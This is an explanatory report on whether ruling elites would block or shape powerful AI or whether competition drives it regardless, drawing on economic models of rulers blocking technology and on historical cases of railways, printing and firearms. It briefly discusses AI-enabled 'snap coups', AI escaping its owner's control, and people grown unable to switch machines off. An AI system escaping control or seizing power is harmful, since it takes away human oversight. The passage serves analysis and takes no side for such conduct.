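# Would elites control powerful AI, or does competition drive it whatever they want?

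## What are the two claims about elites and AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing programs or weighing evidence. As it has grown more capable, people disagree about who, if anyone, decides how far it goes. One view is that those who already hold power will decide. On this view, very capable AI threatens their position, so they will either stop it or use it for their own ends. The opposing view is that nobody decides, because companies' desire for profit and states' fear of their rivals drive the technology forward whatever the powerful want.

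In this report, elites are the small groups with outsized power over a society's decisions: rulers and senior officials, owners and executives of the largest firms, and military leaders. They do not act as one body, and much of the answer depends on this. Powerful AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. Blocking means using power to prevent the development or adoption of a technology, as when a government bans the training of large AI models. Shaping means letting a technology go ahead while deciding its direction, pace, users or owners, as when a government licenses three companies to train those models and reserves the best results for its army. Elites can also shape a technology through its design. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, examined the idea that machines can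 embody particular forms of power and authority. A chatbot whose owner trains it to favour one party would be a clear example.

### The case for elite control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a warning that whoever controlled a system far more intelligent than any human could subvert any existing political or military authority in a "snap coup". A ruler could therefore reasonably want to keep such a system out of other hands. Political economists call this fear the political replacement effect. Incumbents may resist an innovation that would enrich them because it would also reduce their power.

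The claim also covers elites using AI, which is perhaps more likely than blocking it, since a machine that threatens a ruler can also serve one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two such uses. AI could process vast amounts of data to pick out dissenters, and a regime would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a formal model in which elites need majority approval and AI makes it easier to change what the majority thinks. These elites gain by keeping the public divided, because a divided public is easier to sway when their aims change. Where two elites alternate in power, though, each also has a reason to foster cohesion, since its opponent could win back a divided society just as easily. The model is theory, not evidence of what any government has done, but it suggests that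 rivalry changes how elites would use AI even where they firmly control it.

The claim that elites would control powerful AI depends on their being able to control it, as well as wanting to. Its defenders can point out that states write the laws, control exports and can cut off a building's electricity, and that a few firms own most of the computing hardware that matters for AI.

### The case for competition

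The competition claim can hold even if elites are powerful and every president and chief executive would rather go slower. Each of them controls only one state or company, and whoever holds back alone loses ground to the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that do not put accumulating power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. The general term for this is competitive selection, in which groups that adopt a more powerful technology outcompete or absorb those that do not.

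This idea also applies beyond AI. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that the nations that cultivated modern science became dominant, and that others with no such tradition then had to adopt it too. In his account, science spreads through the choices of individual nations, though nobody chooses that outcome.

### What elites want and what they can do

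Both claims are about what elites want and what they are able to do. The elite-control claim is true only if elites have reason to stop or steer powerful AI and are able to. According to the competition claim, elites could want almost anything and it wouldn't make much difference. Elites may or may not have reason to intervene, and may or may not be able to, which gives four possible situations, each with its own prediction.

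| | Elites can stop powerful AI | Elites cannot stop powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites want to stop it** | Development halts, or survives only in a few closed programmes. Bans hold. | Bans and appeals for restraint multiply, and development continues anyway, perhaps abroad or in secret. |
| **Elites do not want to stop it** | Development proceeds on terms that elites set, and would slow if they changed their minds. | Development proceeds, and elites never discover that they could not have stopped it. |

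Blocking belongs in the upper left of the table and shaping mostly in the lower left, while the competition claim occupies the right-hand column. Development continues in three of the four situations, so AI's continued advance rules out very little. It could happen whether elites are getting what they want or are helpless. The two situations in the lower row look identical until somebody powerful changes their mind. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a group with real power tried to slow a technology and others either complied or did not.

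Whether elites can control AI also depends on who is acting and when. A company may be able to stop its own work but not anyone else's, and two governments acting together might manage what neither could do alone. Authorities that can close a data centre today might not be able to restrain systems much more capable than those now running, so whether elites control AI now and whether that control would last are separate questions.

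### What it takes to build a frontier model

How much elites can do depends in part on how many organisations they would have to influence, and there are few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A frontier developer needs huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to power and cool them, skilled researchers, and the capital to pay for it all. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with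 $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also put Anthropic's staff costs for 2025 at $2.9 billion, a figure it calls somewhat speculative. Much of the money is spent on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. Few organisations can raise such sums, and Epoch AI counted five at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

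Later entrants face lower barriers because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the expensive experimentation, Denain and Wu pointed out, though their comparison of three companies was too small to show how much this saves. The two Chinese firms among the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, had spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing over about a year. By October 2026, Z.ai had the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, six to seven months behind the closed models. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leaders together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

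The amount of computation used to train a model may also be a poor guide to how much it matters. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A legal threshold at that number would have missed them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A government would thus have to deal with only a handful of companies to block the next frontier model, but with many more to keep last spring's capabilities from spreading.

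### The debate before frontier AI

In 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul set out the most sweeping precursor to the competition claim. He wrote about *la technique*, which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. According to an encyclopedia article also called *Autonomous Technology*, Ellul held that technique develops by its own rules and that politics, economics and morality do not alter its course. Most people who now speak of an AI race treat competition as the force that drives technology. Ellul went further, holding that technological change had itself become the setting in which firms compete.

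Winner adopted Ellul's idea of autonomy as a label for every view on which technology has escaped human control. He thought political scientists, who usually asked "Who governs?", neglected to ask "What governs?" as well, since the needs of a large technical system may force much the same decisions on whoever holds office. He also quoted the best reply, from Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer who studied the American military economy: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman worried that talk of runaway weapons distracts attention from the officials who order them. Winner granted that such criticism made a good deal of sense, and his own book describes how Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered unleashed technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes. An executive who says the AI race leaves no choice may be telling the truth, but the claim is also a convenient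 excuse, so it is worth checking.

Winner agreed with Ellul only in part. He complained that Ellul's arguments were impossible to falsify, and he held that technology is only semiautonomous, because people let it slip from their control by ignoring its political side. Social constructivist historians objected to the whole idea that technology is autonomous. In their best-known example, the modern bicycle beat the high-wheeler because people came to see cycling as transport rather than sport, not because of an inner drive towards efficiency. The example is evidence against technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. According to the encyclopedia article, Ellul's defenders reply that he was writing about the technological system as a whole, so the fate of one device is irrelevant. This reply leaves little that could count against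 his theory. The competition claim about AI concerns one technology, so the history of other single technologies is relevant to it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, applied the argument to intelligent machines in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He built the essay around a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until they depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off. In the second, humans keep control, but large systems of machines are "in the hands of a tiny elite" that has a firmer grip on the masses and no longer needs their labour. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three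 people. He called the crimes murderous but thought the reasoning was worth confronting.

Joy's own diagnosis was closer to the competition claim. He wrote that companies were developing the new technologies under "financial incentives and competitive pressures", and that the world was moving into the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". But he thought people could still give up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the United States' abandonment of biological weapons. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that the sensible course was to oversee them. Joy assumed that the century's dangerous technologies would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. Training a frontier model does take enormous facilities, which governments can inspect or shut, but a finished model that someone has posted for download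 fits his description much better.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts by others. His question concerns competence as well as preference and capacity, since elites might want safety and have the means to secure it but still fail. He set out a hopeful argument without endorsing it, and credited its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. According to the argument, visible signs will probably precede human-level AI, because performance in most fields improves smoothly. Elites who see the signs will take precautions, as they have against asteroids, and self-interest will motivate them because a disaster would harm them too. These precautions will be enough, partly because leaders can find good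 experts and partly because early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible warning above 10%, thought that elites often fail to act even when amply warned, and expected their precautions to fall short. His examples of elite failure included the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question "probably not" and collected other people's opinions, though he admitted the sample was unrepresentative. The economist James Miller gave another reason for doubt. He thought that private investors in superhuman AI would reason like a gambler who learns that the world will end if a certain horse loses, and so may as well bet everything on it. Robin Hanson, another economist, found Miller's assumptions extreme. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He argued that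 as long as methods of controlling AI remain unsatisfactory, developers have about as much to gain from improving them as from making their systems more capable.

The warning signs, at least, have come. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies each adopt common limits on their models and cross them only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own measurements. In the opinions that Muehlhauser gathered, the cryptographer Wei Dai had raised a similar possibility, that mainstream elites might scramble at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to make a difference.

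## When does a ruling group gain from blocking a technology?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, named the political replacement effect and modeled it mathematically. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology. He would normally welcome it, since richer subjects pay more tax. He blocks it only when the extra income would not make up for the added risk of being overthrown.

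### Players, moves and payoffs

The model has a population of citizens, one ruler, and an unlimited supply of potential replacements for him. Output in each period equals the level of technology, A, which includes institutions that help production, such as courts that enforce contracts. The ruler's income comes from a tax on output. He can take only up to a fixed share, because citizens would switch to informal work that he cannot tax if he took more. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on.

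In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an innovation multiplies output by a factor a > 1 and costs nothing to adopt. A planner who cared only about output would always adopt it, so any refusal must come from the ruler's own interests.

In each period, the ruler first allows or blocks the innovation. Chance then determines how costly it would be to replace him, and the citizens, who can see this cost, keep him or remove him. If they remove him, his successor decides whether to innovate, and always does, because the citizens have already acted and he can't lose office over it in that period. Whoever is then in power sets the tax.

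Replacing a ruler causes upheaval, which reduces the country's output. Acemoglu and Robinson set the average loss at μ if the ruler has innovated and γμ if he has not, where γ is at least 1. Luck moves the actual loss up or down by as much as half a unit. The loss can be negative if the ruler is so incompetent that the country gains from his removal. A high μ means the ruler has a large advantage over his challengers, and a high γ means innovation would destroy much of that advantage.

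This argument depends on the assumption that innovation makes a ruler easier to replace, since otherwise he would never block it. Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons to believe the assumption. New wealth may go to a rival group, which can spend it on contesting power, as factory owners did in the nineteenth century. A ruler who has concentrated his troops in the regions he knows to be dangerous may not know where trouble will start after an economic upheaval. He also holds power because he suits present conditions, so he may be less suited to rule when they change.

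If the ruler has innovated, a successor could offer citizens nothing better, so they remove him only when the cost of doing so is below zero. If he has blocked the innovation, a successor would introduce it, which is worth a − 1 to them, so they remove him whenever the cost is below a − 1. Blocking therefore preserves the ruler's advantage but also gives citizens more reason to remove him. His chance of survival is ½ + μ if he innovates and ½ + γμ − (a − 1) if he blocks, with both kept between 0 and 1. He blocks when his chance of survival from blocking is more than a times his chance from innovating.

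Suppose an innovation would raise output by 10% and halve the ruler's advantage, so that a is 1.1 and γ is 2. The ruler then blocks it if μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41, because he has security worth protecting and the innovation could take it away. He innovates if μ is lower or higher. When μ is near zero, he has almost no advantage to protect, and citizens will probably throw him out if he withholds the innovation. When μ is 0.5 or more, he is certain to survive the change.

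### A simplified version with numbers

This one-period simplification leaves out the citizens and the random costs, and keeps only the ruler's comparison. A ruler's rents, meaning what he gains from holding power, are worth 1 today. His chance of keeping power is p if he blocks an innovation and q if he allows it. The innovation multiplies his rents by a, so he allows it if q × a is greater than p. Here a is 1.5, and the values of p and q in the table are assumed for illustration. In the full model, p and q follow from what citizens choose.

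| Ruler | p (blocks) | q (innovates) | q × 1.5 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.35 | Innovates |
| Contested | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.525 | Innovates |
| In between | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Blocks |
| In between, with a foreign threat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Innovates |

With these rents, a ruler blocks only if innovating would cut his chance of survival by more than a third. The entrenched ruler and the one in between are almost equally safe today, at 0.95 and 0.90, but they decide differently because the entrenched ruler would still be safe after the change and the other would not. It would be hard for an outsider to predict which of them would block by measuring only how firmly each holds power now.

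The last row adds a foreign enemy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, a country is more likely to be conquered the further it lags behind the enemy's technology, and a conquered ruler loses everything. Suppose the country has a two-in-three chance of escaping conquest without the innovation and is certain to escape with it. The ruler's chance of surviving then falls from 0.90 to 0.60 if he blocks the innovation but stays at 0.50 if he allows it, and he switches from blocking to innovating. This is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain Japan's industrialisation after American warships arrived in 1853.

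However, under the model's assumptions, such a threat can favour innovation by at most one further factor of a. If a is 1.5, a ruler with a p of 0.90 and a q of 0.35 would block even under the gravest threat, since 0.35 × 1.5 × 1.5 is 0.79, which is less than 0.90.

The source of the rents also matters. Suppose the innovation doubled output. If all his rents grew with output, the ruler in between would allow it, because 0.50 × 2 is 1.00, which is more than 0.90. If half of them came from something that does not grow, such as feudal dues on land, his total would rise only to 1.5. He would then block as before, because 0.50 × 1.5 is only 0.75. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that blocking is more likely where office brings large fixed rents, and less likely where a constitution limits what officeholders can take. An educated workforce also makes blocking less likely, because industry then yields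 more. In this version of the model, blocking may eventually end by itself. Each new ruler innovates on taking power, so output rises slowly until the taxes on it outweigh the fixed rents, though this may take a very long time.

### Why the winners cannot buy the ruler off

If an innovation makes a country richer, those who gain from it could in principle pay the ruler to accept it. In the simplified example, the ruler in between would agree to innovate if he were sure of a pension worth 0.30 after losing office, which his successor could easily pay out of rents of 1.5. Economists associate this reasoning with the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain freely will make any change that increases the total to be shared.

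The bargain fails because the ruler has to give up his veto now and collect the pension later, from people who by then hold the power he once had. They would have every reason to stop paying, and he could not make them continue unless he had kept so much power that he did not need the promise.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, the economic historian Mokyr (1996) gives more ordinary reasons why compensation is rare. It is hard to identify the losers from a new technology and measure their losses, people may behave differently if they expect compensation, and each winner would rather let the others pay. He adds that compensation does sometimes happen, and sees modern welfare and farm support partly as examples. A deposed ruler, however, has nothing comparable to the votes that farmers keep after losing their markets.

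### Is the motive lost power or lost income?

Other economists looked for resistance among people who stand to lose income. Mokyr thinks most resistance to new technology in history had such economic reasons, but that owners of machinery seldom fight because they can buy the new machines. Lancashire mill owners who had relied on water power, for example, lost money on their old sites but made it up by investing in steam. Mokyr expects more resistance from skilled workers, who spent years learning their skill and may be too old to learn another.

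These losers have to go outside the market because they can't use it to stop other people from buying a product. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes a struggle first over who should decide about a technology and then over the decision itself. Opponents who expect to lose in the market may do better with a regulator, a court, a referendum or a mob.

*Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) models the skilled worker's problem as a vote, with no ruler involved. People live for three periods and must work with a technology for two of them to become managers in it. New technologies draw away the young workers whom managers of old technologies want to hire, so these managers vote for a tax that amounts to a ban on new technologies. The young vote against it. Depending on how many people have old skills at the start, the economy either keeps growing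 or stagnates permanently. The later published version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996), finds long cycles instead. Past innovators get new technologies prohibited, and innovation resumes only after those innovators have left the economy.

In *Monopoly Rights*, Prescott and Parente (1997) blame coalitions of suppliers, such as groups of workers, for blocking technologies. These coalitions have the sole right to sell their services to every firm using a given production process. Prescott and Parente calculate that ending these arrangements could roughly triple a country's output with no more labour or capital.

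Acemoglu and Robinson borrowed their term from a related idea about firms. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer does, because part of what it earns from the innovation merely replaces profits it already had. If it earns 6 now and would earn 10 afterwards, it gains 4, while a newcomer would gain the full 10. *Product Innovation Incentives* notes that Arrow's result applies to a monopolist that doesn't fear someone else innovating first, and shows that the result can be reversed when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper process. Unlike Arrow's monopolist, a ruler can forbid others from innovating, and he fears losing his office.

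In an earlier paper, *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) gave two reasons for thinking that groups block change more from fear of losing power than from fear of losing income. First, they found few cases in which people who had only income to lose stopped a major economic change. The Luddites, the English weavers who fought mechanisation, failed. Second, a group strong enough to ban a technology should also be strong enough to tax it. They imagine a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with a better method. If his power is secure and the method is enough of an improvement, he lets the rival in because he earns more by taxing the rival than he did from his own sales. With an improvement that large, he would block it only if he might lose control of the government as a result, though his lost profits would still add to his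 reasons for blocking.

Their main test is the landed aristocracy of nineteenth-century Europe. They argue that industry threatened landowners' income everywhere, but that its effect on landowners' power varied. The landowners of Britain and, from the 1850s, Germany expected to stay in control and did not block industry, but the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared revolution and resisted even railways.

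The British case is weaker evidence than it looks, because landowners who were still getting richer had little reason to resist, whichever theory is correct. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves report that land rents and prices in Britain rose during the first half of the nineteenth century and fell only from the 1870s, and that many British aristocrats had other investments.

Germany is a more persuasive example. The Junkers, the landed nobility of Prussia, had opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. They dropped their opposition after joining the industrialists in a coalition known as the coalition of iron and rye, and from the 1870s they used the power they still held to obtain protection for their crops. The theory predicts roughly this outcome, in which a group keeps its power and uses it to compensate itself. But the theory doesn't explain how the coalition came about,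 as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in their conclusion.

Europe's craft guilds are the awkward case for Acemoglu and Robinson. According to Mokyr, guilds across most of the continent eventually fixed prices, prescribed methods and restricted entry so tightly that they stifled innovation. As late as 1772, the printers' guild took legal action to stop one of its members from building a better press. Guild masters were protecting their livelihoods, and although they had the right to forbid an invention, it is hard to see how they could have taxed the inventor instead. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that limits on taxation might explain blocking, but give this possibility little weight.

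But guilds did poorly when the state sided with the inventor. Armourers in Paris stopped three coppersmiths from making an improved helmet in the 1560s, until King Charles IX overruled them. In 1855 Vienna's cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had found a new way to make furniture from bent wood. The court dismissed the suit and gave his workshop imperial privileges. Much of the demand for a ban may come from people who would lose income, but they usually need someone in power to grant it, and that person has other interests.

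*Testing the political replacement effect* (Leonida, Maimone Ansaldo Patti and Navarra, 2013) also provides some statistical support. It examined 102 countries from 1980 to 2005 and found, as Acemoglu and Robinson predicted, that the amount of reform does not simply rise or fall with political competition. However, it measured market-oriented reform, not the adoption of technology, and a government selling a state airline is in a rather different position from one deciding whether to allow a new machine.

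### When would rulers block AI?

Applied to AI, the model implies that a ruling group is likely to block the technology when it expects AI to reduce its power, faces limited political competition at home, and faces only weak threats from abroad.

A ruler would block AI only if he expected a large loss of power. If AI tripled his rents, for example, he would block it only if it cut his chance of staying in power by more than two-thirds. People who expect AI to bring enormous growth should therefore expect less blocking, except by rulers whose rents come from sources that AI would not increase. Another exception is a ruler who takes seriously the warning that a superhuman system, or whoever controls it, could seize power outright. His chance of staying in power with AI would then be close to zero, and no increase in rents would make up for that. A ruler who sees AI as a good way to identify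 dissenters would expect it to increase both his security and his income, and in the model rulers always adopt such a technology.

Political competition is harder to apply to AI. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, all citizens gain equally from innovation, so they punish a ruler who blocks it. But actual voters may expect AI to take their jobs. In Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, a majority skilled in the old technology votes to ban the new one, and Mokyr suspected that democracy and continuous innovation could conflict. An elected government might therefore restrict AI because it faces strong competition for office, the reverse of Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction. Whether competition for office leads a government to allow AI or restrict it depends on how widely people expect to share in the gains.

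A government that fears falling behind a rival state has a reason to allow AI, even if it dislikes what AI might do to its own position, but only if having AI makes the government safer. In the model, the danger comes entirely from the enemy, and better technology always reduces it. If the AI itself might escape its owner's control, building it first adds one danger while removing another. The enemy in the model also makes no decisions, whereas two real governments might each allow AI only because the other does.

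The argument so far concerns what rulers want. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a ruler who blocks an innovation succeeds for as long as he stays in office, so nobody in the model smuggles it in or develops it secretly. They also assume that he can only allow or block the innovation, not shape it. Yet their account of Japan describes something in between, in which the government strengthened its hold on the country and left much of industry to a few wealthy families under its supervision. A ruler who can change who owns a technology can raise his chance of staying in power if he allows it, so he may not need to block it.

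The ruler in the model also knows the average cost of replacing him, with and without the innovation, though he can't foresee the cost in a given period. Real rulers have to guess, and they can be wrong. Britain's landed elite was at first confident of controlling the political system, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, but it eventually lost that control, partly to groups that industry had created. Rulers have even less experience to guide them with AI, so they may allow a system that will displace them or ban one that would have done them no harm.

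Finally, the model has a single ruler, while a real ruling group may be divided over a technology. Sultan Selim III of the Ottoman Empire, who took the throne in 1789, wanted to reform his army, finances and economy, partly because he feared Russia. The janissaries, his own elite soldiers, were among the established groups that saw the reforms as a threat. In 1807 they and their allies deposed him, and the empire's highest religious authority issued a ruling to justify it.

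## Did past rulers manage to stop technologies that threatened them?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler's ban always works. Real rulers had to find the forbidden machines and make their own officials obey, often while a neighbour was already using the technology. Before 1914, some held a technology back for decades or even centuries, while others failed almost at once.

### Railways and factories in Russia and Austria-Hungary

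Emperor Francis I of Austria, who ruled until 1835, feared that factories would create a class of workers who carried the ideas of the French Revolution. His government banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and barred new machinery from the country until 1811. He later rejected plans for a steam railway, "lest revolution might come into the country". The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

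The refusal ended in 1836, a year after Francis died, when the banker Salomon Rothschild obtained a concession for a steam line running north from Vienna. The government remained suspicious, though, and the empire had only about 1,600 km of track in 1850. The revolution Francis had feared came anyway, in 1848. The government responded by freeing the peasants and then promoting industry quite vigorously.

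Tsar Nicholas I of Russia took the throne in 1825 while putting down a revolt by army officers. His officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. His finance minister, Egor Kankrin, also thought railways encouraged pointless travel. An 1849 law banned new spinning mills and iron foundries in Moscow and required anyone opening a weaving or dyeing works there to get the military governor's permission.

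Nicholas did not oppose railways as consistently as his reputation suggests. He allowed a short line from St Petersburg to the palace at Tsarskoe Selo, which opened in 1837, and then overruled Kankrin to build one from St Petersburg to Moscow, which could carry troops. Still, Russia had only about 500 km of railway in 1850, when the German states had nearly 6,000 km and Britain nearly 10,000 km. The economic historian Metzer gives Russia "a mere 1,000 or so miles" (1,600 km) up to the middle of the century, but that figure fits 1860 better than 1850.

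Some of this gap would have existed under any tsar. Munro (2013), in *Russian Railways and Economic Development*, counts serfdom, primitive farming and vast distances among the main barriers to Russia's development. The change of policy after the Crimean War of 1853–56 is therefore better evidence of the government's role than the low starting point. Russia had no railway south of Moscow, so supplies for its army in the Crimea travelled by cart, while the British laid a line from their harbour to the siege works in about seven weeks. Nicholas died during the war, and his son, Alexander II, concluded from the defeat that backwardness left Russia exposed. He began building railways on a large scale, and Russia had more than 10,000 km of track by 1870 and about 70,000 km by 1913. Foreign capital and the end of serfdom in 1861 helped, but the distances were as vast as before, so the government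 had probably caused much of the delay.

Nicholas's fears were also reasonable. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that industry brought unrest to Russian cities and political change that culminated in the 1905 revolution.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s. But the Ottoman government did not license anyone to print in Turkish, which then used the Arabic script, until 1727. İbrahim Müteferrika received the licence and published his first book in 1729, nearly three centuries after Europeans began printing with movable type.

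It is unclear whether Ottoman sultans banned printing. Bayezid II is usually said to have banned it on pain of death in the 1480s, and his son Selim I to have renewed the ban in 1515, but nobody has produced either decree. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottomans adopted only in the nineteenth century. A later update to *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) reports that the earliest source Schwartz found was André Thevet, a French friar who wrote a hundred years after Bayezid's supposed decree. The missing decrees prove little by themselves, however, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553.

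Other visitors disagreed about the reason. Count Marsigli, an Italian soldier and printer who had been a prisoner of the Ottomans, denied that any ban existed and wrote that the Turks did not want to ruin the city's copyists, whom he put at 90,000. The Habsburg ambassador Busbecq had reported in 1560 that the Turks thought scripture would no longer be scripture if it were printed. Nicolas de Nicolay, a French traveller of the same period, wrote that Jewish printers could publish in Greek, Latin or Hebrew but "are not permitted to print the Turkie or Arabian tongue".

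Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, infer some kind of severe restriction from the licence of 1727, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. Pearse likewise concludes that printing was banned in practice, whatever the ban's legal form. But the sultans did not object to printed books as such. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed works in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts from the 1690s that were block-printed in Arabic script in the empire, possibly on the government's orders and possibly as forgeries. The evidence fits a restriction on producing books in Arabic script much better than a general ban on printing.

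Coşgel and colleagues argue that a sultan would want such a restriction to protect the religious scholars who helped him collect taxes. These scholars preached that he had a right to rule, and they could interpret the law in his favour. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the crop, could lawfully be as much as half. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, whose authority depended on teaching in person. A student had to read a text aloud to a master before he could teach it himself.

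In Coşgel and colleagues' model, θ measures how productively people use a new technology, and θ = 1 means they don't use it at all. Output is proportional to θ, and the share of output that the ruler can collect is proportional to e^(γθ), where γ is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. His revenue is therefore proportional to θ × e^(γθ), which is highest when θ = −1/γ.

Suppose a technology could at best double output, so θ could be as high as 2. If γ is −0.4, unrestricted use raises the ruler's revenue by 34%, and he allows it. If γ is −0.8, unrestricted use would lower his revenue by 10%, but stopping at a θ of 1.25 raises it by 2%, so he permits some uses and forbids others, which is a form of shaping. If γ is −1.2, any use lowers his revenue, and he bans the technology.

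The model also accounts for how hard a restriction is to enforce. An official can see at a glance which alphabet a printer is using, but has to read a book to judge its contents. Coşgel and colleagues suggest that this is why the Ottomans at first restricted a script rather than particular titles.

They compare printing with gunpowder to show that the Ottomans were not simply hostile to new things. The janissaries began using firearms within decades of first encountering them in the 1380s, and by the middle of the sixteenth century most of them carried guns. Guns strengthened the sultan by winning territory and by making soldiers better at collecting taxes.

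By 1727 the religious hierarchy had become much less useful to the Ottoman sultan. A few families had taken over its highest offices, and corruption had damaged its reputation in the provinces, where the government now relied more on local notables. Coşgel and colleagues think this is why the sultan could tolerate printing. Even so, the licence to print excluded religious books until 1802.

This account has two problems. First, if scholars had been the obstacle, they would probably have resisted the new press, but the chief jurist approved it and four religious figures supervised the proofreading. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that scholars and calligraphers later ran much of Ottoman printing and made careers in it. Second, few books appeared even after printing was permitted. Istanbul's licensed presses issued only 33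 titles in the rest of the century, and according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. Weak demand may have done as much as the sultans to keep the press out, although religious books, which would probably have sold best, were still illegal.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese armies adopted guns within a few years of Portuguese traders' arrival in 1543 and were using them in huge numbers by the end of the century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese then abandoned them for more than 200 years because guns let a peasant kill a trained warrior and took the dignity out of fighting. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Campaigners for gun control still cite the book.

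Historians have shown that guns never disappeared from Japan. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, cites surveys that counted 1,630 firearms owned by villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. Villagers used guns mostly against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops.

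In 1588, the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons. The order, known as the "sword hunt", named firearms in its first article but only swords in its second. According to Enomoto, its main purpose was to set apart the warrior class, the only people allowed to carry a pair of swords. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed Japan from 1603, later required permits for guns, and villages kept track of who held them. Even rebellion did not lead to general disarmament. After the government crushed a major rising in 1638, the lord of one rebel area confiscated 324 firearms, but his successor gave them back the following year.

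Perrin was more accurate about gunmaking than about gun ownership. From 1607 the shogunate controlled one of the main gunmaking centres, where gunsmiths needed official approval for orders. The gunsmiths of Sakai, near Osaka, produced 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most a few hundred a year by around 1700. Peace had reduced demand, so production would probably have fallen anyway. But *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the historian Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended both production and innovation. The timing partly supports him, since output fell most sharply after the government tightened its rules. Without abolishing guns, Japan's rulers thus decided who could make them and what people could use them for, and the design hardly changed.

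These controls lasted for about two centuries. During that time Japan fought no foreign war, and the government limited overseas trade to a few closely watched partners. The controls were already weakening in the early nineteenth century, when outlaws acquired illegal guns and villages armed themselves in response. Japan began importing modern weapons soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

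### Crossbows, printing presses and textile machines

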